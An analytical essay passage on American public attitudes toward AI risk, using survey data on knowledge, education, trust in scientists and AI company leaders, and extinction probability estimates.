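People who say they know more about AI worry more about it, and the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be chance. Age does not explain the pattern, because younger people claim more knowledge but are no more concerned than older people. However, people rated their own knowledge, and someone who has read a lot about AI because it frightens her will say she knows a lot. The poll also asked about concern in general, which could mean concern about jobs or deepfakes.

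Concern about AI barely varies with formal education. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. The share who thought AI very or extremely risky for society was between 48 and 49 percent among people with a high school education or less, those with some college and those with a four-year degree. In Annenberg's survey, the heaviest users of AI were the least pessimistic, which is the opposite of the pattern for knowledge of AI. Together, these results give little support to the idea that informed people have considered the warnings and dismissed them.

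Distrust of scientists is no better as an explanation. Eom and colleagues grouped people by how much they trust science as a source of knowledge and guidance. Those with low trust were the most likely to call AI very risky, at 53 percent, compared with 44 percent of those with moderate trust and 48 percent of those with high trust. Only 18 percent of the low-trust group expected large benefits from AI, half the share in the high-trust group. Their distrust of scientists seems to extend to the technology scientists build.

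That scale measures trust in science, not in AI companies, and Americans trust scientists far more. In 2024, 76 percent told the Pew Research Center that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. In September 2026, only 24 percent told Quinnipiac that they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. A warning from Bengio should therefore persuade more people than the same warning from Amodei, though nobody has tested this.

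### Whether the public discounted the warnings at all

Many Americans give AI catastrophe a higher probability than a skeptic would. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in October 2025, nearly a year before Coxon resigned, 53 percent told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In AI Impacts' latest survey, only 26 percent of researchers gave an outcome that bad at least a 25 percent chance.

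The comparison overstates the public's alarm, because "somewhat likely" is not a number and people are poor at estimating the odds of rare events. When FRI asked a sample of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5 percent. When it first showed people the odds of some rare events and let them answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, so neither figure looks like a settled belief. The public members of FRI's 2026 panel also thought the smaller disaster of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was less likely than the experts did, giving it a 35 percent chance. Anyone who thought extinction likely by the same date would have to give the smaller disaster a much higher probability.

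A fair number of people who tell pollsters that AI may end humanity are probably expressing unease more than making a forecast. Other people doubt the warnings, which is enough to explain their inaction. But doubt cannot explain why, in Jain's poll, voters who called extinction likely ranked AI hardly any higher than other voters did.
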